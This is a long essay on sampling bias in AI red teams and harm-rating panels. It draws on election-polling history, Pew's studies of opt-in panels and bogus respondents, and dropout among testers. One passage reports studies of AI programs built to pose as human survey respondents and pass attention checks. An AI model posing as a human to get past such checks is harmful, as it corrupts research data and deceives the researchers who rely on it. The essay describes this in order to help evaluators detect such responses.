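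A quota sample can have a valid margin of error if the statistician supplies a model to replace random selection. Deville (1991), in *A theory of quota surveys*, derived formulas for such margins from a model of either how people answer or how the sample came about, and the margins are only as good as that model. AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) similarly lets members give a measure of precision for a non-probability survey only if they describe the model, how they validated its assumptions and how they calculated the measure. Otherwise, they must state that the sample was a non-probability one and that they give no such measure. Under that rule, the evaluator in the example could report that 29 percent of her 400 quota-recruited testers flagged the conversation, but she couldn't add "plus or minus 4.4 points" without those disclosures.

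### Random samples need a model too

Defenders of quotas can reply that this standard would also rule out most random polls, since so few people answer them. Georgetown University describes a New York Times poll that had a 1 percent response rate and a stated margin of error of 1.5 points, which assumes that everyone responded. In a comment on *Survey Statistics* (2025), a blog post about Bailey's work, Andrew Gelman quotes a paper in which he and a co-author call random sampling "a distant benchmark for real-world polls". They argue that pollsters have to adjust for known differences between the sample and the population, however they find their respondents.

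The reply is correct about the assumption. When 1 percent of people answer, the pollster has to assume that they resemble the other 99 percent within each demographic group, which is the same assumption of ignorable selection. In the hypothetical red team, frequent AI users are three and a half times as likely to join as occasional users. If they were also three and a half times as likely to answer a random invitation, the result would be the same 29 percent.

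Random selection still ensures that, apart from chance differences, the people invited resemble the population in every respect, including traits that nobody measured or thought of. Scientific American's *The Secret Sauce in Opinion Polling* compares this to stirring a soup before tasting it. Quota sampling is more like taking a spoonful each from the top, middle and bottom of an unstirred pot.

Bailey (2024), in *Contemporary Polling and Nonignorable Nonresponse*, calls the method "random contact" because people are invited at random but choose whether to answer. The people contacted then replace the population in Meng's identity, and f becomes the response rate. At a response rate of 40 percent, the multiplier is 1.2 instead of 158. A nine-point error would need a correlation of about −0.15, so the tendency to stay away would have to be strong, rather than a difference of one or two people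 in every 100,000.

The pollster also knows how many people didn't answer, which limits how wrong the result can be. If 80 percent respond, the true figure must lie within a range 20 points wide, whatever the other fifth think. At low response rates the range is too wide to be useful. Chooi cites a calculation by Dominitz and Manski that allows for uncertainty about how non-respondents lean, which raises one poll's reported error from about 3 points to about 49. For 400 volunteers out of 10 million users, the range runs from almost 0 to almost 100 percent.

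Researchers who contact people at random can also test the assumption. *Modern Polling* describes running two versions of a survey at once, one with an ordinary response rate and one that pays people enough to raise it. If the answers differ, willingness to respond is probably related to the opinion being measured. An evaluator can try the same thing inside an opt-in panel by raising the pay for half of the invitations. But that only compares eager panel members with reluctant ones, so it provides no evidence about users who never joined.

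## How quota samples have performed in election polling

An election is a good test of a sampling method because the true result is known soon after the last poll. The table compares the lead in the final polls with the lead in the count. An error in the lead is about twice the error in each side's share, because a voter wrongly credited to one side is also missing from the other.

| Election | How pollsters found people | Lead in final polls | Actual lead | Error in points |
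|---|---|---|---|---|
| US 1936, *Literary Digest* | Postal ballots, no quotas | Landon by 14 | Roosevelt by 25 | 39 |
| US 1936, Gallup | Quotas | Roosevelt by 11 | Roosevelt by 25 | 14 |
| US 1948, Gallup | Quotas | Dewey by 5 | Truman by 4.5 | 9.5 |
| Britain 1992 | Quotas | Labour by about 1 | Conservatives by about 7 | About 8 |
| Britain 2015 | Quotas, online or by telephone | Roughly a tie | Conservatives by 6.5 | About 6.5 |
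| Britain 2024 | Mostly opt-in panels with quotas | Labour by about 17 | Labour by about 10 | About 7 |
| US 2026, House of Representatives | Mixed methods | Democrats by about 9 | Democrats by about 14 | About 5 |

The 1936 figures count only the two main candidates. Most of these elections are known for their polling errors, so the table can't show how often quota polls go wrong, and is more useful for examining why they do.

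### From 1936 to 1948

In 1936 the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, mailed about 10 million mock ballots, mostly to people it found in telephone directories and car registration lists. About 2.4 million people replied, and the magazine forecast an easy win for the Republican, Alf Landon. George Gallup used quotas and a far smaller sample, and correctly forecast that Franklin Roosevelt would win.

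The usual explanation is that people with telephones and cars were richer than average. Using a 1937 survey that had asked people about the ballots, the political scientist Peverill Squire concluded in 1988 that this explained only part of the error. Landon's supporters were also more likely to return their ballots, and the magazine would have named the right winner if everyone who received a ballot had returned it.

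Gallup's correct forecast of the 1936 election did a lot for the reputation of quota sampling, even though he understated Roosevelt's lead by 14 points. His error was smaller in 1948, at 9.5 points, but that year he wrongly forecast that Thomas Dewey would beat Harry Truman. Roosevelt won by so much in 1936 that Gallup still picked the right winner despite the larger error.

A committee of the Social Science Research Council, an American academic body, reviewed the 1948 polls and found that pollsters had erred mainly by misjudging undecided voters and by stopping interviews too early to catch a late shift toward Truman. The quotas had also let interviewers choose whom to approach, and they had approached too many educated people. Many American pollsters then turned to random selection. Red teams recruited online have no interviewers, but they can still include too many graduates because graduates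 are more likely to sign up.

### Britain in 1992

British pollsters later moved in the opposite direction. They all used random samples in the 1950s but had almost entirely switched to quotas by the mid-1970s, according to *Resource to Support A-Level Politics*, a teaching guide from the Archive of Market and Social Research.

*Why the pre-election polls get it so wrong* (Heath, 2015) describes the Market Research Society's review of the 1992 polling failure. The review gave three reasons why pollsters underestimated the Conservatives: some voters changed their minds late, Conservatives refused interviews more often, and the quotas were faulty. Some quota targets were wrong, particularly for the size of the working class, and some of the traits used to set quotas, such as age and gender, were only weakly related to how people voted.

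A quota with the wrong target causes an error however carefully recruiters fill it. Census quotas, for example, set the wrong targets for a claim about chatbot users. A quota on a trait only weakly related to how people vote is harmless but doesn't help much. If men and women vote alike, interviewing the right number of each doesn't improve the estimate.

The survey researcher Roger Jowell and his colleagues thought the review was not critical enough of quota sampling. They believed the method itself was the problem and better quotas wouldn't fix it. Pollsters mostly followed the review and began adjusting their samples by political traits, such as which party people remembered voting for last time. Heath grants that this probably made the polls more accurate, but he says it compensates for a bad sample without addressing what made it bad.

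### The 2015 inquiry

By 2015, eight of the nine companies in the British Polling Council weighted by past vote or party, but eleven of the twelve final polls still underestimated the Conservative lead. Their results fell between a two-point Labour lead and a one-point Conservative lead. This suggests that poorly chosen traits were not the whole problem in 1992. YouGov questioned 10,307 people and found a tie, as did a company that questioned 1,009. The twelfth pollster, SurveyMonkey, questioned 18,131 people and got the lead about right, but only because it underestimated both main parties by more than three points.

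The polling industry set up an inquiry made up mostly of academics. In *Report of the Inquiry into the 2015 British general election opinion polls*, Sturgis, Baker and colleagues (2016) tested eight possible causes of the polls' error. They ruled out calculation mistakes by obtaining the companies' raw data and reproducing every published estimate for the final polls. They then looked for evidence of how much each of the other causes had contributed.

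- **Late changes of mind.** Several companies had questioned the same people again after the election. The inquiry compared the two sets of answers and concluded that late switching explained at most about one point of the error.
- **Turnout.** Labour supporters might have said they would vote and then stayed at home. The inquiry recalculated the polls using only people who later reported voting, and the results still ranged from a two-point Labour lead to a half-point Conservative one.
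- **Lying.** Conservatives might have hidden their intentions. But they would have had to keep lying to the pollsters after the election while telling the truth to other survey organisations.
- **Postal, overseas and unregistered voters.** The way pollsters handled these groups had no detectable effect.

Unrepresentative samples were the remaining explanation. The inquiry team recognised that ruling out the other explanations is weak proof when the evidence against each one is imperfect, so they also looked for direct evidence.

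The best evidence came from two surveys that used random selection, the British Election Study and the British Social Attitudes survey. Their interviewers went to randomly chosen addresses, picked one adult at random in each, called back repeatedly, and never replaced anyone who refused. Just over half of those selected took part. The two surveys found Conservative leads of 7 and 6 points, and the actual lead was 6.5.

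The random surveys probably gave a different result because they reached different people. The comparison isn't perfect, because both surveys took place after the election, when people may claim to have backed the winner. But the polling companies' follow-up interviews also took place after the election and still showed a close race.

The team then compared the polls with the random surveys group by group. The older people in the polls hadn't voted like other older people, so the samples' only fault wasn't the number of older people they contained. Pollsters had found too few Conservatives within some age bands and regions, and even their figures for people who had voted Conservative in 2010 were off. This violates the assumption that selection is ignorable within each cell. Weighting couldn't fix the problem, because giving older respondents more weight only gave more weight to an untypical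 set of older people. Sturgis and colleagues concluded that the pollsters' adjustments "did not mitigate this basic problem to any notable degree".

It is harder to say what was unusual about the people in the polls. In three online polls that recorded exact ages, the over-65 group had too few people over 75 and almost nobody over 90. This shortage could hardly have affected the results, because the Conservative lead was 21 points among people over 74 and 22 points among those just below that age. An evaluator who fills a demographic gap in a red team may likewise make little difference to its findings.

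Political interest is a more convincing explanation. Far too many poll respondents said they had voted in 2010, especially among those aged 18 to 24, most of whom had been too young to vote then. According to the statistics magazine Significance, both YouGov and researchers at the British Election Study concluded that the samples had too many politically engaged people. The equivalent for a red team would be too many people interested in AI.

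### When random samples did no better

Random samples have also performed poorly in some elections. In Britain's 1970 election, the three pollsters that used random samples missed the Conservative lead by 7.6 points on average, while the two that used quotas missed it by 5.4. In February 1974, the two companies with the largest samples, both random, were furthest from the result. Five or six polls are too few to rank the methods, but these results show that random selection does not guarantee a better forecast.

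American pollsters had similar trouble more recently. According to AAPOR's *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling Report* (2022), national polls in 2016 came very close to Hillary Clinton's lead in the popular vote, but polls in a few key states misjudged the race. In *An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls*, Pasek, Mercer and colleagues (2025) put the average error in state presidential polls at 5.7 points in 2016, 4.8 in 2020 and 3.0 in 2024. These averages mix random and opt-in samples. But Pew Research Center acknowledges in *Why and how we’re weighting surveys for past presidential vote* that its own surveys, which use random recruitment, also underestimated support for Donald Trump, and did so in 2024 even after weighting by party.

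The official review of the 2020 US polls couldn't determine why they had understated Republican support. It suggested that Republicans who agreed to take part were more likely than other Republicans to support Democrats, according to The Week's *2020 polls badly understated support for GOP candidates, review finds*. If so, American pollsters had the same problem as British pollsters in 2015, and random selection didn't prevent it, since people could still decline to answer.

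Pasek and colleagues found no consistent relationship between how pollsters drew their samples in 2024 and the size of their errors. Polls drawn from official lists of voters sometimes did slightly worse than opt-in panels. Results from the November 2026 midterms were similarly mixed. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, compared five pollsters' final polls in close Senate races. The New York Times and Siena, who call people at random from voter lists, missed the lead by an average of 2.1 points. AtlasIntel, which recruits people as they browse the web, missed by 2.4, and YouGov, which uses an opt-in panel, missed by 4.0. Each average covers only five or six races, so the order could easily change next time.

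Quota and opt-in polls have therefore often done about as well as the random polls they compete with, and an evaluator with a small budget could fairly cite this in their favour. But most of those random polls have very low response rates, whereas the random surveys that did much better in 2015 got answers from more than half the people they selected. Dimock (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, adds that some opt-in pollsters have decent records but often disclose so little about their methods that outsiders can't tell good modelling from educated guesses.

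Polls that meet the same quotas can still give different results. In May 2016, before Britain's referendum on leaving the EU, the polling company ICM published two polls conducted on the same dates. Its telephone poll had Remain ahead by 8 points, and its online poll had Leave ahead by 4. Leave won by about 4 points. British pollsters commonly used quotas for both kinds of poll. Part of the gap between the polls may come from people answering differently to an interviewer than online, but part probably comes from who each method reached.

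### What pollsters have that red teams lack

Modern polls get much of their accuracy from weighting by past vote, and nothing similar exists for harm judgments. Past vote works unusually well because most people support the same party each time and pollsters know the exact share of voters who chose each candidate in the previous election.

Pasek and colleagues measured how much weighting helps by applying it to raw 2024 data that pollsters had shared. Before weighting, the samples overstated the Democrats' lead by 8.6 points on average. Weighting by demographics reduced this error to 5.5 points, almost two thirds of its original size. Adding people's reported 2020 vote reduced it to 3.4, though that figure is based on fewer samples because some lacked the 2020 vote. A red team that relies on demographic quotas alone makes only the first of these corrections.

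To copy the second, an evaluator would need a question that predicts harm judgments about as well as past vote predicts the next vote, and would need to know how all users would answer it. Pew's experience suggests that using past vote itself would do little, though politics may affect what people find offensive. When Pew added past vote to its weights, 182 of 184 survey results moved by a percentage point or less. One of the other two, the share of people who see at least some discrimination against transgender people, fell by 2 points, and that question is closer to a harm judgment than most. But Pew was already weighting by party, so the effect could be larger in a red team that ignores politics.

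Even a good weighting variable can mislead when the population changes. Kennedy (2026) reports in *Weighting Polls on Party Affiliation and Past Vote* that almost 70 percent of US national polls were weighted by party or past vote by 2024. Pollsters adopted this practice partly because they kept missing Trump's supporters. In the 2026 midterms, their polls erred in the other direction. Rothschild (2026) asks in *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* whether the corrections for earlier errors helped cause the new one.

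In *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, Morris (2026) mostly blames the polls' errors on the models pollsters used to predict who would vote. The models that relied most on voting history seem to have done worst. In his own polls, people who said they would definitely vote favoured Democrats by 15 points, close to the expected 14-point result. Morris runs one of the polls, so he has an interest in defending the samples, but his estimate of how many Trump supporters had switched sides also matched a large survey of actual voters.

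Before the 2015 UK general election, eleven pollsters agreed that the race was close, and the result showed that they were wrong. Without an election, their agreement would have looked like strong evidence. Red teams have no equivalent result to check their findings against, so five companies that recruit from similar panels could all be wrong in the same direction for years without finding out.

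Even though election results provide a count to check polls against, people pay less attention to polling errors when the polls pick the right winner. The 2024 British polls overstated Labour's lead by about as much as the 2015 polls understated the Conservatives', but caused much less alarm because Labour won easily. Polls in the 2026 midterms also "captured the direction" of the result (Keeter, 2026, *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*), but generally understated the Democrats' advantage. A correct direction is little reassurance to an evaluator who wants a percentage.

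### What makes votes harder to measure

Some causes of polling error don't apply to red teams. A pollster has to predict what people will do, while an evaluator asks what they think of a reply in front of them. Dimock says that surveys are well suited to measuring attitudes, but predicting turnout will always be imperfect because people are bad at predicting their own behaviour. A harm rating doesn't depend on turnout and leaves raters no time to change their minds. If Morris is right about 2026, most of that year's error has no direct equivalent in red teaming.

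Nearly all of the polling error remained after the 2015 inquiry allowed for turnout and late switching, and it came from who had taken part. This finding is the best answer to a defender of quotas who might argue that elections make the method look worse than it is. An evaluator also has to estimate who uses the chatbot, much as a pollster has to estimate who will vote.

A better argument for quota samples is that their errors in election polling have been fairly small. The British polls of 2015 were the worst in decades, yet on average they missed the Conservative share by only 3.9 points and the Labour share by 2.7. Elections are often close enough for errors of that size to matter, but a developer deciding whether to fix a reply rarely cares whether 30 or 34 percent of users object to it. If quota-sampled red teams were as accurate as those polls, they would be good enough for most decisions.

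The election record doesn't show that quota-sampled red teams are as accurate as polls. Pollsters kept their errors to 3 or 4 points with adjustments that red teams can't make. People's reasons for taking part in a red team are probably also more closely tied to their answers. Members of a general survey panel may answer questions about shopping one day and politics the next, so the party they support gives them little reason to join or stay away. People who find slurs upsetting have a reason to stay away from a red team. The resulting bias could be small, but the polling errors aren't evidence that it is.

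The 2015 inquiry's comparison with random surveys is the most useful part for evaluators to copy, because it doesn't depend on an election. They could show a few of the replies the red team saw to a random sample with a good response rate, ask the same question, and compare the answers overall and within each quota cell. If women under 30 on the red team objected half as often as women under 30 in the random sample, evaluators would know that filling the quota hadn't made those red teamers typical of their group.

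## Checking who the testers are: opt-in panels, false profiles and dropout

Comparing women under 30 on a red team with women under 30 in a random sample assumes that the testers really are women under 30. On an opt-in panel, the recruiter often has only the testers' own reports to confirm this. Some people may lie to qualify, and others may leave because the work upsets them. If the quota is still filled, the team's demographic table won't show either problem.

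### Pew's comparison of six samples

Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* (2023) describes a direct test of quota samples on questions other than voting. In June and July 2021, Pew put the same questions to 29,937 US adults in six samples of about 5,000 each. Three samples came from panels that recruited by posting invitations to randomly chosen addresses. The other three came from opt-in sources and filled quotas for age by gender, race and ethnicity, and education. Pew weighted all six the same way and compared the answers with 28 known figures on topics such as health, work and family life, mostly from government surveys.

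The opt-in samples were off by 5.8 points on average, and the random panels by 2.6. The source of the opt-in respondents made little difference. The average error was 6.1 points for the sample from a single panel, 6.4 for the one from a marketplace that pools many panels, and 5.0 for a blend of the two. The opt-in samples did better on one question, turnout in the 2020 election. They were within 3 points of the true figure, while the random panels overstated it by 8 or 9, probably because people who join random panels are unusually interested in politics and civic life.

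On 25 of the questions, Pew could also check the answers group by group. The average opt-in error was 11.2 points for people aged 18 to 29 and 10.8 for Hispanic adults, compared with 3.6 for each group on the random panels. For people aged 65 and over, the opt-in error was 2.6. This is surprising if the errors come from who joins the panels, since older members are probably less typical of their age group than younger members are of theirs.

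The explanation seems to be that many of the "young" respondents were lying. Pew asked whether people had received each of four government benefits in the past year: food stamps, Social Security, unemployment pay and workers' compensation. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* reports that, according to government data, only 0.1 percent of adults had received three or four of them. In the opt-in samples, between 6 and 9 percent said they had, as did 15 to 18 percent of those who gave an age under 30. If they were all telling the truth, such people would be at least 60 times as common in the opt-in samples as in the country.

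Some respondents apparently said yes to everything. In the opt-in samples, 8 percent answered yes to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions, as did 15 percent of those who said they were under 30 and 19 percent of those who said they were Hispanic. On the random panels, the figure was 1 or 2 percent in every group. Pew can't prove that these people were lying, but it concludes that much of the opt-in error came from bogus respondents, who answer without regard to truth to collect the payment.

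### Why false profiles collect in scarce cells

Someone who lies about receiving benefits will probably lie about age and ethnicity too, so Pew does not conclude that young or Hispanic people lie more than others. Researchers are short of young and Hispanic respondents, so claiming to be young or Hispanic gets a person into more paid surveys. The form may also have contributed. Hispanic ethnicity was a yes-or-no question, and the menu for year of birth started with the most recent years, so claiming to be 70 took more scrolling than claiming to be 20. Pew didn't test which explanation was right.

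Quotas give people another reason to lie about who they are, because once the common cells are full, only members of the scarce groups can still get paid work. Suppose a panel of 10,000 people includes 500 bogus respondents, and 100 of them claim to belong to a group that makes up 1 percent of the genuine members. The group has 95 real members, so more than half of the people available for that cell have false profiles. If the same 100 claimed to be women over 50, who are a quarter of the genuine members, they would make up only 4 percent of the cell. Equal quotas therefore add places in the cells where false profiles are likely to be most common.

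Habitual yes-answers would directly inflate a question like "Is this reply harmful?" Suppose 30 percent of genuine testers would say yes at every age, but 15 percent of the cell for under-30s are bogus and always say yes. The evaluator measures

0.15 × 100% + 0.85 × 30% = 40.5%

among the young. If the cell for over-65s has no bogus respondents, she also reports that young people object more often by about 10 points, when there is no difference at all. A reply that no genuine tester minds would still appear to offend 15 percent of the young.

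Weighting doesn't help, because it assumes the reported ages are true. The evaluator can estimate the size of the problem by asking a random half of the cell whether the reply is harmful and the other half whether it is acceptable. If nobody is undecided and everyone answers truthfully, the two shares of yes-answers should add up to about 100 percent. If 15 percent of the cell say yes to whatever they are asked, the shares should add up to about 115 percent.

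### Removing bogus respondents

*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) compared three ways of catching bogus respondents. It used a November 2024 Pew survey of 11,114 people, drawn without quotas from a marketplace of opt-in panels.

The first method was trap questions about things that almost nobody has done. Ten percent of respondents said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6 percent claimed to use Fizzypress, an invented social network. Mercer flagged anyone who said yes to at least one of four such questions.

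The second was Sentry, a commercial prescreening system from CloudResearch. It asks people a few questions before the survey starts and checks their device and location for signs of fraud. The third was voter-file matching, in which the pollster asks for a name and address and keeps only people who match a record in a national voter database.

| | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter-file matching |
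|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents removed | – | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Said yes to 10 or more of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Same, among people giving an age of 18–29 | 10% | 2% or less | 4% | 25% |
| Same, among people saying they were Hispanic | 13% | 2% or less | 3% | 18% |
| Gave a nonsensical or otherwise suspect written answer | 12% | 7% | 5% | About 12% |
| Average effect of answer order | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |
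| Reported 2024 vote | Tie | Harris by 3 | Harris by 6 | Harris by 7 |

Voter-file matching made most of the measures worse because it removed mainly honest people. About half the sample refused to give a name and address. Only 3 percent of them had said yes to 10 or more questions, compared with 12 percent of those who agreed. Some bogus respondents gave details good enough to match a real voter, though perhaps not their own. Some panels run identity checks when people join, and these may work better, but Pew didn't test them.

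The table probably makes the other two methods look better than they are. Trap questions are yes-or-no questions, so removing everyone who says yes to them is bound to reduce yes-saying, and Sentry includes a written question of its own. Answer order is a fairer test. Careful respondents should give the same answer wherever it appears in the list, while careless ones tend to pick whatever is near the top. Trap questions and prescreening cut that effect roughly in half, which suggests a good number of careless respondents got through.

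Screening also changes the makeup of the sample. Sentry removed nearly half the participants, and nobody knows how many of them were honest. It flagged people with no more than a high school education 13 percentage points more often than graduates. Red teams already tend to have too many graduates, and a similar screen could make that worse. An evaluator who fills quotas before screening will also lose the most people from the scarce cells, so it is better to screen first.

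Screening out bogus respondents doesn't correct bias among the genuine volunteers who remain, as the voting question shows. Donald Trump won the election by about 2 points, but the unscreened sample had him tied with Kamala Harris, and all three screening methods moved the estimate further from the true result. Bogus respondents had mostly claimed to have voted for Trump, probably because he had won (in Pew's 2021 survey, they mostly claimed to have voted for Joe Biden). Their answers had partly offset the excess of Harris voters among the genuine respondents.

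### AI programs that complete surveys

Researchers used to be able to spot bogus respondents by their careless answers, but an AI program can answer carefully. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that completes surveys while posing as a human. The program passed about 99.8 percent of standard attention checks, according to *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026).

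AI programs that can complete surveys are now cheap to run. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) ran nine of them through a survey 40 times each. Some cost nothing beyond electricity. Each program failed at least one check, but no single check reliably caught all nine. Written answers separated the programs from 3,242 human respondents better than timing or ratings did.

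An evaluator may not be able to tell from one tester's answers whether a program wrote them. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) reports that existing methods do little better than chance when a program answers in character as an invented person. Pooling clues from all of a respondent's answers helped. Given one human and one program, the pooled method would rate the program as more suspicious about 75 percent of the time, up from 61 percent.

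Researchers disagree about how many AI programs are answering online surveys. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 companies that supply survey respondents. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the study flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 of the companies, but about 16 percent of 400 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where Anthropic recruited most of its 2022 red team. The flagged answers were poor, which suggests that they came from older scripts rather than modern AI. Prolific funded the study and supplied the detector, and Westwood objects that outsiders can't test the detector.

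Chen, Urminsky and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, found much higher figures. Between 6 and 41 percent of participants failed their AI tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4 percent of people tested in person. Some of those who failed online may have been inattentive humans, since people probably concentrate better with a researcher in the room. Both studies found that platforms differ a great deal, so an evaluator needs evidence about the platform she used.

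Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up a false account on a panel that tracks its members over time. The point is reasonable, although one of the five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The argument applies less to a marketplace that supplies people from many sources.

Real people can also use a chatbot to answer for them. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific members who used it at least weekly to 712,930 submissions. ChatGPT had helped with 1 percent of them, and 21 people made almost two thirds of the assisted submissions. Researchers approved payment for 99.6 percent of the assisted submissions, including all 60 for which the instructions were known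 to forbid AI. The true rate could be higher, because these members agreed to share their records and most also used other AI services that the histories didn't cover.

About half of the assisted work involved ratings, choices or other short answers, which Prolific's detector for AI-written text doesn't cover. If a rater asks ChatGPT whether a reply is harmful, the evaluator gets ChatGPT's opinion instead of the rater's. At a rate of 1 percent, this would barely change a measured percentage. The risk is greater for attackers, because their job is to write. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (Lin, 2026) puts reported use of language models at close to a third in crowd work that involves a lot of text.

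### Who agrees to read abuse

Honest testers can also be unrepresentative of their quota cell if the work puts some people off. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* describes several stages at which people can drop out. The researchers wanted to recruit students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, a group that many Koreans look down on. Their advertisement warned of offensive content about applicants' education, and 117 people volunteered. Nobody knows how many others read the warning and did not volunteer. The researchers excluded seven volunteers who showed signs of trauma and selected 20 people.

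Those 20 spent 45 minutes provoking chatbots into insulting people like them, and their distress rose sharply. Five reacted in ways that led the researchers to recommend follow-up support, and one asked to stop ten minutes early. However, 14 said 45 minutes was too short.

Excluding the seven was right, but it probably removed some of the people who would have found the replies most harmful. Among those who took part, people who were more sensitive to bias also tended to make more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.49). With only 20 people this is weak evidence, but if it holds more widely, a team that loses sensitive people also loses some of its better attackers.

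Commercial suppliers sometimes screen raters for emotional resilience. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that tests whether AI models give unsafe or culturally offensive replies in six Asian countries and territories. One of the two companies that supplied its raters interviews candidates to judge how well they would cope with disturbing content. This protects workers, but it also selects raters who are harder to upset than other people of the same age and sex.

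Testers can also select themselves out of particular tasks after they start work. At Anthropic, Ganguli and colleagues encouraged attackers to choose topics they could tolerate. People reviewing finished conversations saw a preview first and could skip any they didn't want to read. The ratings of a conversation may therefore leave out the people it would have upset most. The reviewers reported few negative emotions, but the survey was optional and they received it only after completing ten tasks, so it missed anyone who had already quit because the material disgusted them.

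Refilling the quota hides this kind of dropout. Suppose 60 percent of women under 30 would flag a set of conversations, and a third of the women who would flag them quit partway, while everyone else finishes. Of every 100 who start, 80 finish, and 40 of those would flag the conversations. If the recruiter replaces those who quit until 50 women have finished, the quota is filled, but the measured rate is 50 percent instead of 60.

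### When a few testers do most of the work

A quota fixes the number of people in each group but not how much each person contributes. Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 workers, who produced 38,961 attacks. About 50 workers wrote about 80 percent of these, averaging roughly 620 each, compared with 28 for the others.

One way to express this is as the number of equally active testers who would give the same concentration, which is 1 divided by the sum of everyone's squared share of the attacks. If the 50 wrote equal numbers and so did the other 274, the result is

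1 / (50 × 0.016² + 274 × 0.00073²) ≈ 77.

The team of 324 was closer to a team of 77 in the variety of its attackers, and any further inequality within the two groups would lower that figure.

A team balanced by quota can still produce unbalanced attacks if some workers write far more than others. If half of the 324 workers had been men, including 40 of the 50 most active, men would have written about 73 percent of the attacks. Nobody can check whether something like this happened, because Ganguli and colleagues collected the data anonymously and couldn't link workers' traits to their attacks. Only 115 of the 324 answered the demographic survey. None of them was aged 18 to 24, two were 65 or over, and one was Hispanic.

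The most active testers aren't necessarily the best. Anthropic paid Mechanical Turk workers for each set of five conversations, which rewarded speed, and some reused a template that asked for an insulting term for one group after another. Workers also varied widely in skill. Ganguli and colleagues reanalysed their results to account for very active and very skilled workers, and their main comparisons between models hardly changed. This makes their findings about which model is easier to attack more credible, but it doesn't show which harms the public would run into.

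If the aim is to find failures, attackers can reasonably do different amounts of work. For ratings, the evaluator should either cap how many each person gives or average each person's ratings before averaging across people. Otherwise, a rater who judges 600 conversations counts 20 times as much as one who judges 30.

### What to check and disclose

The evaluator should name the panel and say whether it supplied its own members or bought them from other panels. She should also say how the panel verified identities, and whether it recorded people's traits before they knew which groups the study wanted. Asking for year of birth again at the end and comparing it with the panel's record is an easy way to catch some false profiles. She should report how many tasks each person completed, or at least the share of all tasks completed by the most active tenth of testers.

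The most useful disclosure is a count, for each cell, of everyone who was lost along the way. The numbers below are invented.

| | Women 18–29 | Women 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the invitation | 160 | 72 |
| Declined after the content warning | 50 | 14 |
| Removed by quality checks | 36 | 2 |
| Quit before the end | 24 | 6 |
| Finished | 50 | 50 |

A report that gives only the bottom row makes the two cells look equally good. Suppose 30 of the 50 younger women who finished (60 percent) flagged a reply, and 15 of the 50 older women (30 percent) did. If the checks removed all the bogus respondents and nobody else, 124 genuine younger women opened the invitation, and 74 of them never gave an answer. Depending on what those 74 think, the share of all 124 who would flag the reply could be from 24 to 84 percent. For the older women, the range is 21 to 50 percent. The extremes are unlikely,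 but the ranges overlap, so dropout alone could account for the difference between the groups. Neither range covers women who never saw the invitation.

Evaluators can disclose only what the supplier passes on. Parrish and colleagues are more open about this than most, and their account of Pluralis shows how incomplete the information can be. For India, they received the age, sex, religion and location of 12 raters, four for each language. All the Hindi and Tamil raters were Hindu. For Singapore and part of the Korean work, the details came from a voluntary, anonymous survey that 34 of 107 contributors answered. The supplier hadn't collected the religion of the Singapore raters, although these raters had to judge, among other things, whether replies broke religious taboos.

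The Singapore raters worked in Malay and Tamil groups, with no group for Chinese Singaporeans, who are most of the population. Parrish and colleagues list this as a limitation and don't treat the ratings as a national consensus. The Singapore raters also agreed with each other far more than those in India, Pakistan or Taiwan did, so someone who saw only the agreement scores might consider Singapore's ratings among the most trustworthy in the benchmark and miss the omission. Evaluators can avoid discovering such gaps after the work is done by specifying in the supplier's contract which traits they need and how many raters each cell requires.

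## Choosing quota variables: which traits predict harm judgments

An evaluator has to decide which traits are worth paying for before she writes quotas into a supplier's contract. A quota on a trait removes bias only if the trait is related both to whether people take part and to how they judge harm.

### When a quota removes bias

Suppose people either have a trait or don't, and selection is ignorable within each of the two groups. The error in the team's overall percentage is then

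error = imbalance × gap,

where the imbalance is the share of testers with the trait minus the share of users with it, and the gap is the flagging rate of people with the trait minus the rate of people without it.

In the hypothetical team of 400 testers, the share of frequent AI users was 30 percentage points too high, and these users flagged the conversation at a rate 30 points lower than occasional users did. Multiplying the two differences gives the −9-point error found earlier. A quota on AI use would have removed the entire error.

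A quota removes no bias if the groups judge harm alike, as with men and women who vote the same way, or if each group volunteers in proportion to its share of the user population. For example, if people under 30 object much more than older people but volunteer in exactly the right proportion, a quota on age only prevents the sample from including too many or too few of them by chance.

An evaluator can often estimate how far the share of people with a trait on her team differs from the share among users by comparing the team with a census or a usage survey. To estimate how much harm judgments differ by that trait, she needs people with and without it to judge the same outputs. Several studies have collected such judgments, mostly for demographic traits.

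### Insults aimed at the rater's own group

Some outputs insult one group in particular, which is the clearest reason to expect a gap in harm judgments. Weidinger and colleagues tested this in STAR. They recruited 313 people in the United States, of whom 225 attacked a Google chatbot and 286 rated conversations. Most did both, but nobody saw the same conversation twice. The participants produced 8,360 conversations in January 2024.

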